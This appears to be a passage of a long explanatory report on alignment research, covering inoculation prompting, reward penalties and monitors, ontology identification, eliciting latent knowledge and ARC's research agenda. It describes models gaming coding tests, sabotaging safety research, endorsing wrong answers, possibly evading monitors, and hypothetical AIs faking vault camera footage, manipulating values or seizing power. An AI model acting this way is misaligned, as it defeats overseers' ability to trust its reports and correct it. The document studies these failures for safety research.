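Developers can use this dependence deliberately. In *inoculation prompting*, they add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the bad behaviour, and leave it out when people use the model. Two teams published the idea in 2025. In their simplest experiment, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish, all in capital letters. When the training prompts said "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, though still often in capitals. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour in general.

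They also used the method against *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow fault makes a model behave badly in unrelated ways. A model trained to write insecure code, for example, may start expressing hostility to humanity. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts almost completely prevented the wider misbehaviour, although the models still learned the narrow fault.

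*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on data that taught a useful skill together with cheating, flattery, toxicity or a misleading rule of thumb. In one experiment, every sample program cheated by working only on the test case shown. With two of the four inoculating instructions tested, the model still wrote more correct programs after training than before. It had apparently learned to format code and follow instructions without picking up the habit of cheating.

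*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) describes a related method called *recontextualization*, in which developers generate answers under prompts that discourage misbehaviour and then train the model on those answers under prompts that permit it. The perfect-labels experiment did the reverse, generating answers under a prompt that encouraged hacking and training on them under a neutral one. In both cases, changing the prompt changes what the model learns from the same answers.

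In the studies by Tan, Wichers and their colleagues, models were trained to imitate examples. MacDiarmid and colleagues tried inoculation in reinforcement learning, where a model produces its own answers and receives rewards for them. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) summarises their results. Models that learned to hack coding tasks went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. Telling the models during training that hacking was acceptable prevented most of this wider misbehaviour more reliably than the other remedies, although the models still hacked.

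### Where inoculation fails

Jose and Stastny reproduced this result with Llama-3.3-70B, using 103 coding problems with incorrect tests. Models that learned to hack without inoculation became more misaligned. Models told that "reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case" also hacked, but scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to hack. Golechha and colleagues had found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models they tested, so the effect may depend on the model or the training tasks.

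Jose and Stastny also tested whether they could inoculate a model in advance. They trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. The model then described reward hacking favorably and defended it in debate. But after it learned to hack, it became more misaligned than models not trained on the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

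The same technique worked when it created a new association. A model was first trained on documents that linked reward hacking with judging actions by their consequences. When it then learned to hack, it started to reason about ethics in terms of consequences. Jose and Stastny suggest that creating new associations is easier than breaking old ones. The model appeared to have accepted the reassuring belief in both cases, which is worrying for developers because asking a model what it thinks of a behaviour may reveal little about how further training will change the model.

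Even successful inoculation may only hide the behaviour. Africa and Holmes tested an improved version that mixes clean examples into the training data. In the informative tests, between 12 and 32 per cent of the models' answers were misaligned when a user typed the instruction from training. Their own method replaces the instruction with an invented word that users can't type, which reduced the figure to 8 per cent at most. But it barely reduced flattery in a maths task, where a Qwen model with no triggering prompt still endorsed a user's wrong answer 27 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent without inoculation. An attacker with access to the model's parameters could also find prompts that brought back much of the bad behaviour in two of the three models.

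Accidental triggers may be a bigger problem for ordinary users. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that a cue about quarantine in the system prompt raised a model's misalignment score from 0.21 to 0.51, and a cue about simulation raised it to 0.43. Prompts that negated the original instruction often triggered the behaviour too. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the prompts most likely to trigger the behaviour put the model in an internal state similar to its state during inoculated training, and that this similarity was a better predictor than similarity in wording. That evidence is correlational and comes from one family of models.

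Wichers and colleagues had already found inoculation fragile. In their flattery experiment, the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". Early results also suggested that the protection might weaken with longer training, and two of their six models became more willing to misbehave when asked. Despite these weaknesses, Africa and Holmes report that Anthropic used the method in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6.

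A related approach is to tell the model how trustworthy its feedback is. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) trained a model to say whether a user's answer to a simple sum was correct, but often rewarded it for agreeing with wrong answers. Each prompt included a label for how easily the grader could be swayed. After training, they gave the model a label it had not seen before, for a grader that couldn't be swayed at all. It then accepted 22 per cent of wrong answers on average, compared with 48 per cent for a model trained without labels. The 22 per cent average is misleading because the model learned to use the label well in six of the nine training runs and remained sycophantic in the other three.

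### Repairing the reward instead

Where developers can catch cheating, they can also improve the reward. Wong and colleagues compared several ways of doing so by training a small model, Qwen3 4B, on 992 programming problems. They left a loophole that let the model replace the function that tested its program. Before training, the model tried this in fewer than one answer in a thousand. It learned to use the loophole after about 80 to 100 training steps, and by the end it cheated successfully on about 79 per cent of new problems.

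They tried two remedies that depend on a monitor to flag suspected cheating. A *penalty* lowers the reward for flagged answers, and *screening* leaves them out of training. They ran each combination three times.

| Monitor | Penalty | Screening |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect detection | Almost no cheating | 0.9 per cent cheating |
| Probe that reads the model's internal activity | Almost no cheating | Cheating took hold in one run of three |
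| Another AI model as judge, about 50 per cent accurate | Some protection, but worse learning | Cheating took hold in two runs of three |

With perfect detection, the models even became better programmers than models trained without the loophole. Cheating still rose slowly under screening, although every successful cheat was removed from training. Answers that contained a correct program but also tried to replace the test became more common. As in the perfect-labels experiment, the data still contained the bad habit after the bad outcomes were filtered out.

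A penalty can fail because of simple arithmetic. In this benchmark, a correct program earned 3.5 points and an honest failure earned 0.5. An undetected cheat also earned 3.5, while a detected one earned 0.5. If the monitor caught 90 per cent of cheats, the average reward for cheating was

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8.

A model that couldn't solve a problem therefore did better by cheating than by failing honestly. Cheating became common in one of the runs with this monitor. Increasing the penalty by one point would have lowered the average to −0.1, but false alarms would then have taken more points from honest answers.

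Inoculation protected only partly in the same benchmark, and its effect varied greatly from run to run. In some runs, the model learned the cheat almost as thoroughly as with no intervention. The instruction that protected best also reduced programming performance the most. Khalifa and colleagues found a similar trade-off on their puzzles. Inoculation, penalties and clean imitation data all kept cheating below 20 per cent, but only penalties and clean data preserved the model's ability to solve the puzzles. When developers can detect cheating reliably, improving the reward or the data seems to work better than inoculation.

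### What follows for each subproblem

Strict outer alignment requires an objective that stays safe however hard a system optimises it. None of these experiments had such an objective, yet several models behaved well, so strict outer alignment is not required for systems like these. Nobody has shown whether it is required for much stronger systems.

The methods that tolerate a flawed reward still require developers to know something about its flaws. Wichers and colleagues have to describe the bad behaviour before training, Harris and colleagues have to label how reliable their feedback is, and penalising cheating requires a monitor that can recognise it. These requirements are much less demanding than perfect outer alignment, but they become harder to meet when a system can find flaws its developers have not thought of.

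Strict inner alignment, or exact pursuit of the reward, can be harmful when the reward is flawed. If the six honest models in *Countdown-Code* had cared only about their score, they would have had no reason to solve the puzzles properly. Developers should want exact pursuit only if they already have an objective that is safe to pursue exactly. Strict inner alignment is therefore required on the two-step route and has little value elsewhere.

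The looser version, in which a system's goals carry over to new situations as intended, is easier to defend as a requirement. Any plan that relies on an AI's motives, and not just on secure controls, needs it.

How far these results extend to stronger systems depends partly on when an AI's values form. If Turner is right that early and middle training matter most, experiments on weak models are more relevant than they seem, because a powerful AI would acquire its values while it was still weak. By the worst-case standard, they are less relevant, because a system that understood its training could behave well under any of these methods for reasons of its own. Wong and colleagues may have seen a crude form of evasion. In the runs where cheating took hold, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points, and in one of those runs the model's answers grew too long for the AI judge to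 handle well. They had too few such runs to tell whether the models were learning to avoid detection.

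## Is ontology identification required?

A system's goals can carry over to a new situation only if they still refer to the right things there. If the system's model of the world changes, a goal that its developers defined in terms of the old model may match nothing in the new one. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. An ontology here is the set of objects and states that a model uses to describe the world.

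He gives the example of an agent that knows only classical physics and has to keep a room at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects and may not appear in the model at all. The agent then has no way to tell whether the room is at the right temperature.

De Blanc proposed translating the goal from the agent's old model to its new one. He considers models that have a finite number of hidden states and predict how the agent's actions change the state and what the agent will see. A program searches for a map φ from the new states to the old ones, and another map back, so that each model can reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible. The agent then scores a new state by averaging the scores of the old states that φ assigns to it.

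He tried this on an agent that believed it was in a corridor of four squares and wanted to stand at the right-hand end. The agent then discovered that the corridor had five squares. In the best of ten runs, the program matched the ends of the new corridor with the ends of the old one and split the new middle square about equally between the two old interior squares. The agent still went to the right-hand end, which was the desired result.

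That was an easy case because the agent can see when it has reached the end of the corridor, so its sensors nearly determine the translation. Translation is much harder when the goal concerns something the sensors may not show. De Blanc described his method as ad hoc and too slow for large models.

### Why diamonds are hard to specify

The difficulty remains even without the complexity of human values. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, removed that complexity by asking how to write a program that makes as much diamond as possible, given practically unlimited computing power. Diamond is crisply defined as carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, and a carbon atom has six protons, but nobody knows how to write the program. Paul Christiano commented that he doubted this problem was much easier than the one people really care about.

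Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* separates two things the programmers may not know. They may be wrong about what diamonds are ultimately made of, or they may know this and still be unable to find diamonds in the AI's model.

Arbital illustrates how the first kind of ignorance could cause trouble with an AI that considers only universes of classical atoms and counts the carbon atoms in them. Our universe obeys quantum physics, so none of the AI's hypotheses is true. The simplest one that fits its observations is that a gigantic computer built from classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to the AI's webcam. The AI would therefore try to make diamonds in the imaginary world outside that computer, with unpredictable results for its behavior in ours.

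A sensible agent would instead decide that carbon atoms had been nuclei with six protons all along. According to Arbital, no known formula produces this behaviour, and some of the choices involved depend partly on values. Once the agent learns about neutrons, it has to decide whether carbon-14, which has two more of them than ordinary carbon, counts as carbon. People face a similar choice when they learn that minds have parts and ask how much they should care about a chimpanzee, which has some of those parts. The agent could ask its programmers, but if it defines "programmer" in terms of carbon atoms, it may not be able to find them either.

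An AI would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered new particles, so new physics is not the most likely cause of the problem. And because programmers don't write a neural network's model of the world, even at the start they don't know where in the model diamonds are represented.

### The vault, step by step

ARC's 2021 report is about models of this kind. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu imagine an AI that guards a diamond in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery. It works as follows:

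1. A *predictor* takes the camera's pictures so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next.
2. People watch predicted videos and judge how good each one looks. Another model learns to imitate their judgements.
3. The system searches for the actions whose predicted video gets the best score, and carries them out.

Many of these plans are too complicated for people to follow. One might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look perfect. But the predictor must represent the tampering somehow, or it could not predict the camera's footage so accurately.

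The obvious remedy is to add a *reporter*, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers can train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer and hope it also answers honestly in cases people can't judge.

To find out how this could fail, Christiano, Cotra and Xu suppose that the predictor and people reason with different Bayes nets, which are networks of variables linked by probabilities. They want the reporter to be the *direct translator*, which works out each variable in the human net from the variables in the predictor's net. For example, if the predictor records what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's coordinates and checks whether they lie inside the vault.

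The reporter they fear is the *human simulator*. It works out what a person would conclude from the predicted video and the actions, and gives that as its answer. When a thief fools the camera, the simulator reports that the diamond is safe, while the translator reports that it has gone.

On the training cases, where people judge correctly, the two reporters give identical answers, so training does not favor the translator. If the people labeling the data make a mistake, the simulator scores better because it copies the mistake. This is enough to reject the method under the worst-case standard, although nobody has shown that training would produce the simulator.

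### Better data and extra penalties

Christiano, Cotra and Xu then try to collect data that would tell the two apart. They first suppose that a person operates the vault, tries to fool the other people watching, and labels the result. Say the camera's software has a hundred flaws a person could discover. The operator exploits number 9, while the observers happen to check numbers 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that imitates these observers will get the answer wrong. But one that imitates a more patient observer, who checks all hundred, will get it right, even though it will still miss any trick that no human would think of.

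The next proposal is to have AI assistants teach people more science. But ordinary training might discover useful facts with much less computation than any process that has to explain them. The vault's AI could exploit some property of transistors that people would not have learned about with the same amount of computation.

Finally, they let people adopt the best predictive model, whatever it is. That model may contain no variable for "diamond" or "robber". Because of this ontology mismatch, people could use the model to predict videos but not to label them. Christiano, Cotra and Xu use *ontology identification* for the special case of ELK in which the AI's model does this sort of probabilistic inference and the main difficulty is finding how it corresponds to the human model.

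They also look for properties of the simulator that training could penalise. The simulator has to contain an entire model of human reasoning, whereas the translator needs only a definition of each concept, so penalising complexity might favour the translator. But the model of human reasoning has a fixed size, while the definitions may get longer as the predictor grows, until the simulator is the simpler of the two.

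Another idea is to penalise a reporter for waiting until the predictor has finished computing the video, since an honest answer about the diamond shouldn't depend on the final picture. This fails if a robber rigs the camera first and decides later whether to steal. Once he has rigged it, a bad reporter can predict that people will believe the diamond is safe, and can give that answer before the predictor has worked out whether a theft takes place.

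None of these stories shows that ELK is impossible. Several penalties work against the simplest form of the simulator, and by the end of the report Christiano and his coauthors were no longer sure that the problem had any fundamental difficulty rather than a series of technical ones. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50 per cent.

### What a solution would be sufficient for

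In the ELK report, solving ELK means taking a model trained for some task and producing a version that also answers questions, does the task about as well, and costs about as much to train and run. This version must never give an answer when it unambiguously knows a better one.

The report limits this further to "narrow" questions, such as "Is the diamond in the room?", which have a clear answer for anyone who understands what is happening. This excludes questions like whether something an AI assembled from scratch counts as a real strawberry.

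Ontology identification alone would achieve this only for models that work by inference in a probabilistic model. A trained network might also learn internally or pursue its own goals, and the authors have only a rough hope of dealing with that. They could not say whether ontology identification made up 50 or 5 per cent of the remaining difficulty.

A full solution to narrow ELK would be enough to protect the diamond from tampering, because people could ask about each plan and reject it if the answer was bad, even if they didn't understand how the tampering worked. When Christiano announced a talk on the report, he made the broader claim that even the most straightforward version would go much of the way towards safe deployment of powerful AI.

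The report's plan needs more components than ELK. The report describes Cakey, an AI that learns to bake delicious cakes and eventually seizes power so that it can force everyone to give its cakes full marks. It proposes getting Cakey's skills without training Cakey, by searching for instructions that let people, with AI assistance, bake equally good cakes. ELK would translate any incomprehensible model of the world that those instructions contain. People would then score possible futures by asking plain questions, such as whether humans are alive and safe, and would leave harder questions about what is good to their future selves. They would use the scores to train a new AI.

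If every part worked, the result would be a reward that people would be happy for an AI to maximise. That is strict outer alignment, the objective Turner thinks nobody will find. The new AI might still behave well only during training. The authors hope the techniques behind ELK would help with this too, but don't include it in the solution.

Narrow answers also leave room for manipulation. If tiny machines in Bob's brain influence which "random" number he picks, the report allows the AI to call his choice random, because people have no better explanation of it. An AI could use the same freedom to change people's values gradually without ever giving a clearly false answer.

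On the graph, ontology identification is one input to an AND node for ELK, and ELK is one input to a larger AND node for safe AI. Ontology identification alone is therefore far from sufficient.

### The case that every route needs it

People state their goals and safety checks in human concepts. For an AI to act on "keep the diamond in the vault", its behaviour has to depend on something in its model that corresponds to the diamond. Otherwise it will protect something else, such as a picture of the diamond.

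An informal reversal supports part of this argument. Suppose developers have built an AI that cares only about whether the diamond stays in the vault. They can offer it a choice between a plan they don't understand and a simple plan with a small, known risk of losing the diamond. The AI will pick the first plan only if it expects the risk to be smaller. By varying the known risk, the developers can find out how likely the AI thinks any given plan is to lose the diamond. Anyone who can build this AI therefore also gets an honest reporter for the concept it cares about.

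But the reversal is much weaker than a solution to ontology identification. It covers one concept in one AI, and would not help anyone find the concept of diamonds in an AI that didn't care about them. It also doesn't apply to an approach that relies on secure controls, since an AI under such controls may care about something other than diamonds.

It also separates two meanings of "identification". An AI that acts on a human concept must have something in its model that matches the concept, but its developers may never learn what that something is. Arbital suggests that someone who despairs on learning that the world is only atoms is having an ontological crisis, because their desires don't attach to a picture of atoms as they do to a picture of people. Yet most chemistry students still care about their families, and no one had to locate "family" in their brains first. This is weak evidence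 about AI, for the same reasons as Turner's other comparisons with human values, but it does show that desires can attach to a new picture of the world without anyone identifying the matching concepts.

### Routes that might avoid it

The owner of the vault could walk in and look at the diamond. If it is gone, they have lost a diamond, but they can still retrain the AI or switch it off. Judging an AI by its results requires no access to its model, and it works as long as mistakes are bearable and the AI can't also fool the inspector. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* objects to the similar idea of adding ever more sensors, because sufficiently clever plans might get past them all and people would be in a permanent contest with their own AI. The objection is strongest where a single failure is final, as in a successful takeover, after which nobody could inspect the results and retrain the system.

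People could also restrict AI to work they can check. A proof checker, for example, accepts or rejects a mathematical proof without any information about how the AI represents numbers. Debate tries to extend this approach to arguments too long for a judge to read in full. But people would have to give up plans they can't follow, and Christiano, Cotra and Xu fear that such plans will be so effective that somebody will use them anyway. Whether this bypass reaches the goal therefore depends on how well the safe system has to compete with unsafe ones, which is one of Carlsmith's six components.

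It may also be possible to rely on the AI already having human concepts and using them when it answers. In that case, training it on easy questions might be enough.

The report found that people who were optimistic about alignment usually expected either that honest answers would be easy to get, or that weaker AIs doing checkable work would find a lasting solution. In the conversations it draws on, nobody expected ELK to be a real problem and was content never to solve it. This is some evidence that honest answers matter in the long run, but not that anyone has to solve the worst-case problem, since both groups hope to avoid it.

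### When a translation must exist

The hope that AIs will share our concepts has a mathematical theory behind it. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one agent can be certain that its concepts can be translated into another's, without knowing the other's concepts.

Let Alice be a person and Bob an AI. Both have models of two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between those parts with a hidden, or *latent*, variable, which we can call A in Alice's model and B in Bob's. The theorem uses three conditions:

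- **Agreement.** Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to everything that could happen in X₁ and X₂.
- **Mediation.** Once A is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent of each other, and the same is true of B.
- **Redundancy.** Alice could work out A from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

If agreement and mediation hold, Alice can be certain that A is a function of B, whatever B is, if and only if redundancy also holds. A variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a *natural latent*.

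Temperature is the standard example. If a sealed container of gas is at equilibrium, Alice can measure its temperature from either of two well-separated regions. Once she knows the temperature, she can learn nothing about the details of one region from the details of the other. So if Bob's model fully explains how the regions are related, it must contain enough information to calculate the temperature, even if Bob has never heard of temperature.

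If redundancy holds, X₁ and X₂ both contain A. Everything they have in common has to pass through B, so B also contains A. For the other direction of the proof, Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent variable, because X₁ trivially accounts for its own connection with X₂. He could also use X₂. If A has to be a function of whatever Bob chooses, it must be a function of X₁ alone and of X₂ alone, which is redundancy.

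Like the proof about digital signatures, this covers every case in its class, including models that nobody has built. It also tolerates small errors. If mediation is off by *m* bits and redundancy by *r* bits, Alice's remaining uncertainty about A, given B, is at most

*m* + 2*r*.

Wentworth and Lorell work this out for two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin with unknown bias. The same side is nearly always more common in both batches, so *r* is only 0.058 bits, and *m* is zero. Anyone who knows the coin's bias therefore has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often.

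If "the diamond is in the vault" were a natural latent, a good enough predictor would have to contain the honest answer, but only on average, because the bound averages over all situations. Suppose a thief fools the camera in one case in a million. Even if the predictor's latent variable were useless for locating the diamond in all of those cases, the average uncertainty would rise by only a tiny fraction of a bit. The vault's owners wanted a reporter for those cases, and an AI that searches for plans with good-looking videos could make them common.

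### How much the theorem leaves open

The agreement condition matters more than one might expect. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, a post by the theory's developers, describes two agents who disagree about a million-bit channel. One is almost sure that the output copies the input, and the other is almost sure that the input and output are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a probability of about one in 2⁵⁰, so roughly 50 bits of evidence would change either agent's mind. Yet the first agent's natural latent is the entire million-bit message, while the second agent's is empty.

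Two agents that are 50 bits apart therefore need not have similar concepts. The developers found that a particular way of constructing the latents does better. In the example, it brings the agents to within about 100 bits of agreement on what each value of the latent implies about the channel. They proved a general bound for this construction, but the bound gets worse as the number of variables grows.

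One commenter wondered whether the result was a fault, since a short paper reporting a decisive experiment can rightly change how neuroscientists divide up the brain. Even if so, this doesn't help someone who wants to infer from an AI's accurate predictions that it shares their concepts.

In *Natural Abstractions* (2023), Jenner, Lang and Chan reviewed the earlier work that led to this theorem. Some of their criticisms no longer apply. They objected that the main results held only at infinite distance, although people care about things like the speed of a gear, which matters only nearby. They also found that many claims had only sketches of proofs. The 2025 theorem has a full proof, works for two ordinary observables, and comes with explicit error bounds.

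Their criticism about the choice of variables still stands. If two particles are always on the same side of some point, their positions share information, because each reveals which side the other is on. But a physicist could just as well describe the particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them, and those two quantities share no information. So what counts as a natural latent can depend on how one divides the world into variables. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob agree on the division.

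The most serious objection for ontology identification is that information theory ignores the computation needed to extract information. Jenner and colleagues give the example of a one-way permutation, whose output contains all the information in the input but can't in practice be used to recover it. Similarly, A might be a function of B that no reporter could compute. The theorem proves only that a translation exists, not that developers could find it and run it.

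The theorem also doesn't show that real minds use natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell give an intuitive reason to expect that they do: a system with limited capacity will tend to keep the smallest summary that still lets it make its predictions. Jenner and colleagues wanted experiments on this, and noted that major tests of the theory had not appeared almost two years after its developer announced a project to run them.

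### Do different systems learn the same concepts?

Some evidence suggests that different minds converge on similar concepts. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already divide the world up much as the adults around them do. Wentworth and Lorell also point to the many human concepts that researchers have found inside neural networks, to the success of methods for merging separately trained networks, and to a 2024 study by Huh and colleagues suggesting that modern networks largely converge on common representations. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that convergence is largely the default.

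Jenner and colleagues describe the evidence from machine learning as more mixed. Image-recognition networks often learn similar features and learn to classify examples in a similar order. Human chess concepts also appear in AlphaZero, which plays chess at a superhuman level. But one of the first studies found several features that appeared in one network and not in others. A 2019 study found that repeated training runs of the language model BERT produced models that generalised differently. In 2023, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda trained small networks on a task from abstract algebra. Even networks that had the same design and received the data in the same order learned different representations in different orders.

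Even complete convergence would not solve ELK. A predictor that models people well will probably represent both whether the diamond is in the vault and whether people *believe* it is. Both are human concepts, and training on easy cases equally rewards a reporter that reads off either one. Shared concepts would make the direct translator much shorter, which would help any method that favours simple reporters, but training could still produce a human simulator.

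Experimenters can test for this directly if they know the truth in cases where the data labellers do not. They would train a reporter on easy questions, then ask it about situations designed to fool a human observer. A reporter that answers these correctly is behaving as a translator, at least for that model and those tricks. This result would support the practical hope that honest answers come easily, but it could not meet the worst-case standard, which also covers models nobody has trained yet.

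### Three strengths of the requirement

Whether ontology identification is required depends on how much of it one means.

| What developers need | Routes that appear to require it |
|---|---|
| A method that finds the honest translation in any plausible model, at little extra cost | Routes that must work in the worst case and let AIs carry out plans that people cannot check |
| Honest answers to plain questions from the systems they actually build | Routes that choose among plans too complicated for people to follow, whether or not the method would work in the worst case |
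| An AI whose goals keep referring to the right things, even if nobody knows how | Routes that rely on an AI's motives concerning the outside world |

ARC set out to solve the most demanding version of ontology identification. The arguments about human concepts show only that the least demanding version is required, and only for plans that depend on the AI's goals. A plan in which an AI writes proofs for a checker, under secure controls, may require none of the three versions.

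The middle version is the most likely to matter for avoiding takeover while gaining most of the benefits of superintelligence. Carlsmith's honest question-answerer is a plan of this type. It needs true answers about particular plans from a particular AI, and developers could get them in several ways, including by luck if the AI's concepts happen to converge with human ones. But it would be hard to know that the answers are true, because a human simulator would pass every test for which people already knew the answer. Developers who insist on being confident before they deploy the system may therefore need something closer to the worst-case solution.

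## A worked case: the chain of subproblems in ARC's agenda

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) still wants a solution that works in the worst case, but it has stopped pursuing most of the methods in its 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* presents the newer plan as an interactive diagram that shows more subproblems as the reader zooms in.

Intent alignment, which means that an AI tries to do what its operators want, is at the top of the chain. Alignment robustness and eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) come next. Alignment robustness means that an AI stays aligned on inputs unlike those in its training, which a deceptive model would not do. ELK could help because honest reports of what a model knows could expose one whose actions don't fit what it believes would be helpful. They could also let the training reward reflect facts that the model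 knows and its supervisors don't.

Two tools sit below these in the chain. The first, low probability estimation, starts with a model, a distribution of inputs, and a test that classifies each output as catastrophic or not. *Low probability estimation in language models* defines the task as efficiently estimating the chance that a random input leads to a catastrophic output, even if that chance is too small to detect by ordinary sampling. Developers could then train the model to lower the estimate, even if they had never seen it misbehave.

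*Mechanistic anomaly detection* starts with an explanation of why a model's outputs look good on trusted data. It should then warn the developers if a new output looks good for a different reason. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* applies the idea to the diamond in the vault. The usual explanation of the picture, that the diamond is there, would no longer apply if the AI had tampered with the cameras.

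Both tools need explanations, so heuristic explanations are at the bottom of the diagram.

### Explanations weaker than proofs

A heuristic explanation is a mathematical argument that gives a good reason to expect something without proving it. ARC considers proof too strict a standard for neural networks, but it wants the explanations to be formal enough for computers to find and use, because they may be as large as the network and incomprehensible to humans.

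Twin primes, which are pairs of primes such as 11 and 13, are a good example from number theory. Near a large number N, about one number in ln N is prime. If N and N + 2 were prime independently, both would be prime about one time in (ln N)², or one in 191 near a million. Adding up these chances over all numbers gives an infinite total, so we should expect infinitely many pairs. A better estimate accounts for the fact that the two events are not quite independent, since N + 2 is odd whenever N is.

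ARC conjectures that every surprising mathematical fact has such an explanation, not much longer than the statement of the fact. It calls this the no-coincidence principle. David Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher, considers the Hadamard conjecture a worrying case for the principle. The conjecture is that for every multiple of 4 there is a square grid with that many rows, filled with 1s and −1s, whose rows are all perpendicular to one another. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected it to be true, but when Matolcsi wrote in 2025, ARC had found no simple argument for it.

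Explanations could make rare events much easier to measure. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a hypothetical detector that flags an output as catastrophic only if three conditions hold. If each holds one time in a million, and an explanation shows that they are independent, the chance of catastrophe is one in 10¹⁸. Measuring the three conditions separately takes about three million samples, while finding a catastrophe by chance would take about 10¹⁸.

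### Which arrows mean "all" and which mean "any"

An arrow in the diagram means that solving one problem should help to solve another. ARC says in a footnote that in some places all the subproblems need solving and in others any one is enough, but it doesn't label the arrows to show which case applies. ARC's descriptions suggest the following reading.

| Problem | What goes in | What should come out | What it needs from below |
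|---|---|---|---|
| Intent alignment | A method for training a capable AI | An AI that tries to do what its operators want | All: good behaviour in training, and alignment robustness. ELK can help with both |
| Alignment robustness | An AI that is aligned on its training inputs | An AI that stays aligned on unfamiliar inputs | Any: low probability estimation or anomaly detection |
| ELK | An AI that knows things people don't | Honest reports of what it knows | Any: anomaly detection or a related method |
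| Low probability estimation | A model, a distribution of inputs, a test for catastrophe | The probability of catastrophe | Heuristic explanations |
| Mechanistic anomaly detection | An explanation of normal behaviour, and a new case | A warning if the mechanism has changed | All: a definition of explanation, a way to find explanations, and a way to check whether they apply |

The three requirements in the last row come from ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, which names finding explanations as the main technical risk.

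Low probability estimation and anomaly detection can each partly compensate if the other fails, but both depend on heuristic explanations. In fault-tree terms, this makes heuristic explanations a single point of failure in the diagram. It doesn't show that intent alignment requires them, because the diagram covers only ARC's approach.

The diagram also seems to leave out outer alignment. One reader said it lacked the usual questions, such as what counts as generalising correctly. An AI can only remain aligned on new inputs if there is some standard of good behaviour for it to meet, and by 2026 ARC's list of ingredients included such a standard.

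### Does the bottom node deserve its place?

Dmitry Vaintrob, commenting on the diagram, found ARC's ideas useful but thought the plan relied on the bottom node far more than the evidence justified. He compared the plan to Stephen Wolfram's attempt to rebuild physics from cellular automata, simple programs that update a grid of cells. Wolfram could draw arrows from cellular automata to every part of physics, but the drawing wouldn't be evidence that physics works that way. Vaintrob saw similarly little reason to think that the best explanations of networks would come from assumptions about independence. Such assumptions might help researchers test an interpretation they already had without helping them find one.

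Jacob Hilton, who wrote ARC's overview, said this critique was probably the best he had read since ARC began working on heuristic explanations. He admitted that his reply didn't fully answer it. He was comfortable defending only the broad claim that explanations should be mathematical rather than stories told in words. He wrote that independence was a reasonable best guess and that ARC had spent too much time on even more specific requirements.

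His argument for mathematics was that an advanced AI will have concepts people have no words for, so verbal explanations will fail in the worst case. He also thought an automatic process might find explanations the way training finds networks, by making many small improvements. Vaintrob replied that mathematicians usually find the right tools for a real system by going back and forth between theory and examples.

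Hilton's answer broadens the bottom node, which makes it easier to defend. ARC's route requires some kind of explanation that computers can find and use, and a theory of independence is one way to get it. But the broader node gives researchers much less guidance about what to work on, and Vaintrob's doubt still applies to the particular theory ARC had chosen.

### "Obama" after "Barack"

Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become sceptical of the plan. He thought the plan's ambitious version had about a zero chance of working, while his colleagues usually said 10 to 20 per cent. His biggest worry was *empirical regularities*, facts that a model has simply picked up from its data.

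If someone types "Barack", the language model GPT-2 continues with "Obama". The full explanation involves an election and the history that led up to it, none of which is in the network. An explanation of GPT-2 therefore has to take some facts as given. But if any fact can be taken as given, so can "the model behaves nicely when asked to", and a deceptive model would go undetected.

When Matolcsi was there, ARC didn't plan to draw a sharp line between these cases. It hoped to score explanations by how well they covered the things that mattered, and to limit the computing power of the program searching for them, so that the program would explain the easiest and most important things first. ARC called this problem *capacity allocation*.

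In Matolcsi's example of how this could go wrong, a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory connecting them. An explanation that derives both facts from gravity seems better than one that just lists them. A program rewarded for better explanations might therefore use up its budget rediscovering Newton's physics, which the model never knew, before reaching anything to do with deception.

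Some explanations would also have to mention goals. We expect food in a shop because its staff are competent and their job is to stock the shelves. But saying that the vault's AI is competent and wants the cameras to show a diamond explains the pictures equally well whether the AI is guarding the diamond or faking the footage. Matolcsi never learned how ARC would allow the explanation about the shop and forbid the one about the vault.

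### When the catastrophe detector assumes too much

ARC often made capacity allocation easier by assuming that developers already had a reliable catastrophe detector. The program would then have to explain only why the detector rarely went off.

Assuming a detector as fast as the model would leave nothing to solve, because developers could run it on every output and block the catastrophic ones without needing explanations. ARC therefore assumed a detector that was reliable but too slow to run on every output. Such a detector might be a weaker, trusted model that reasons for a long time about each action of a stronger, untrusted one. ARC hoped to learn from this easier case and later do without the assumption.

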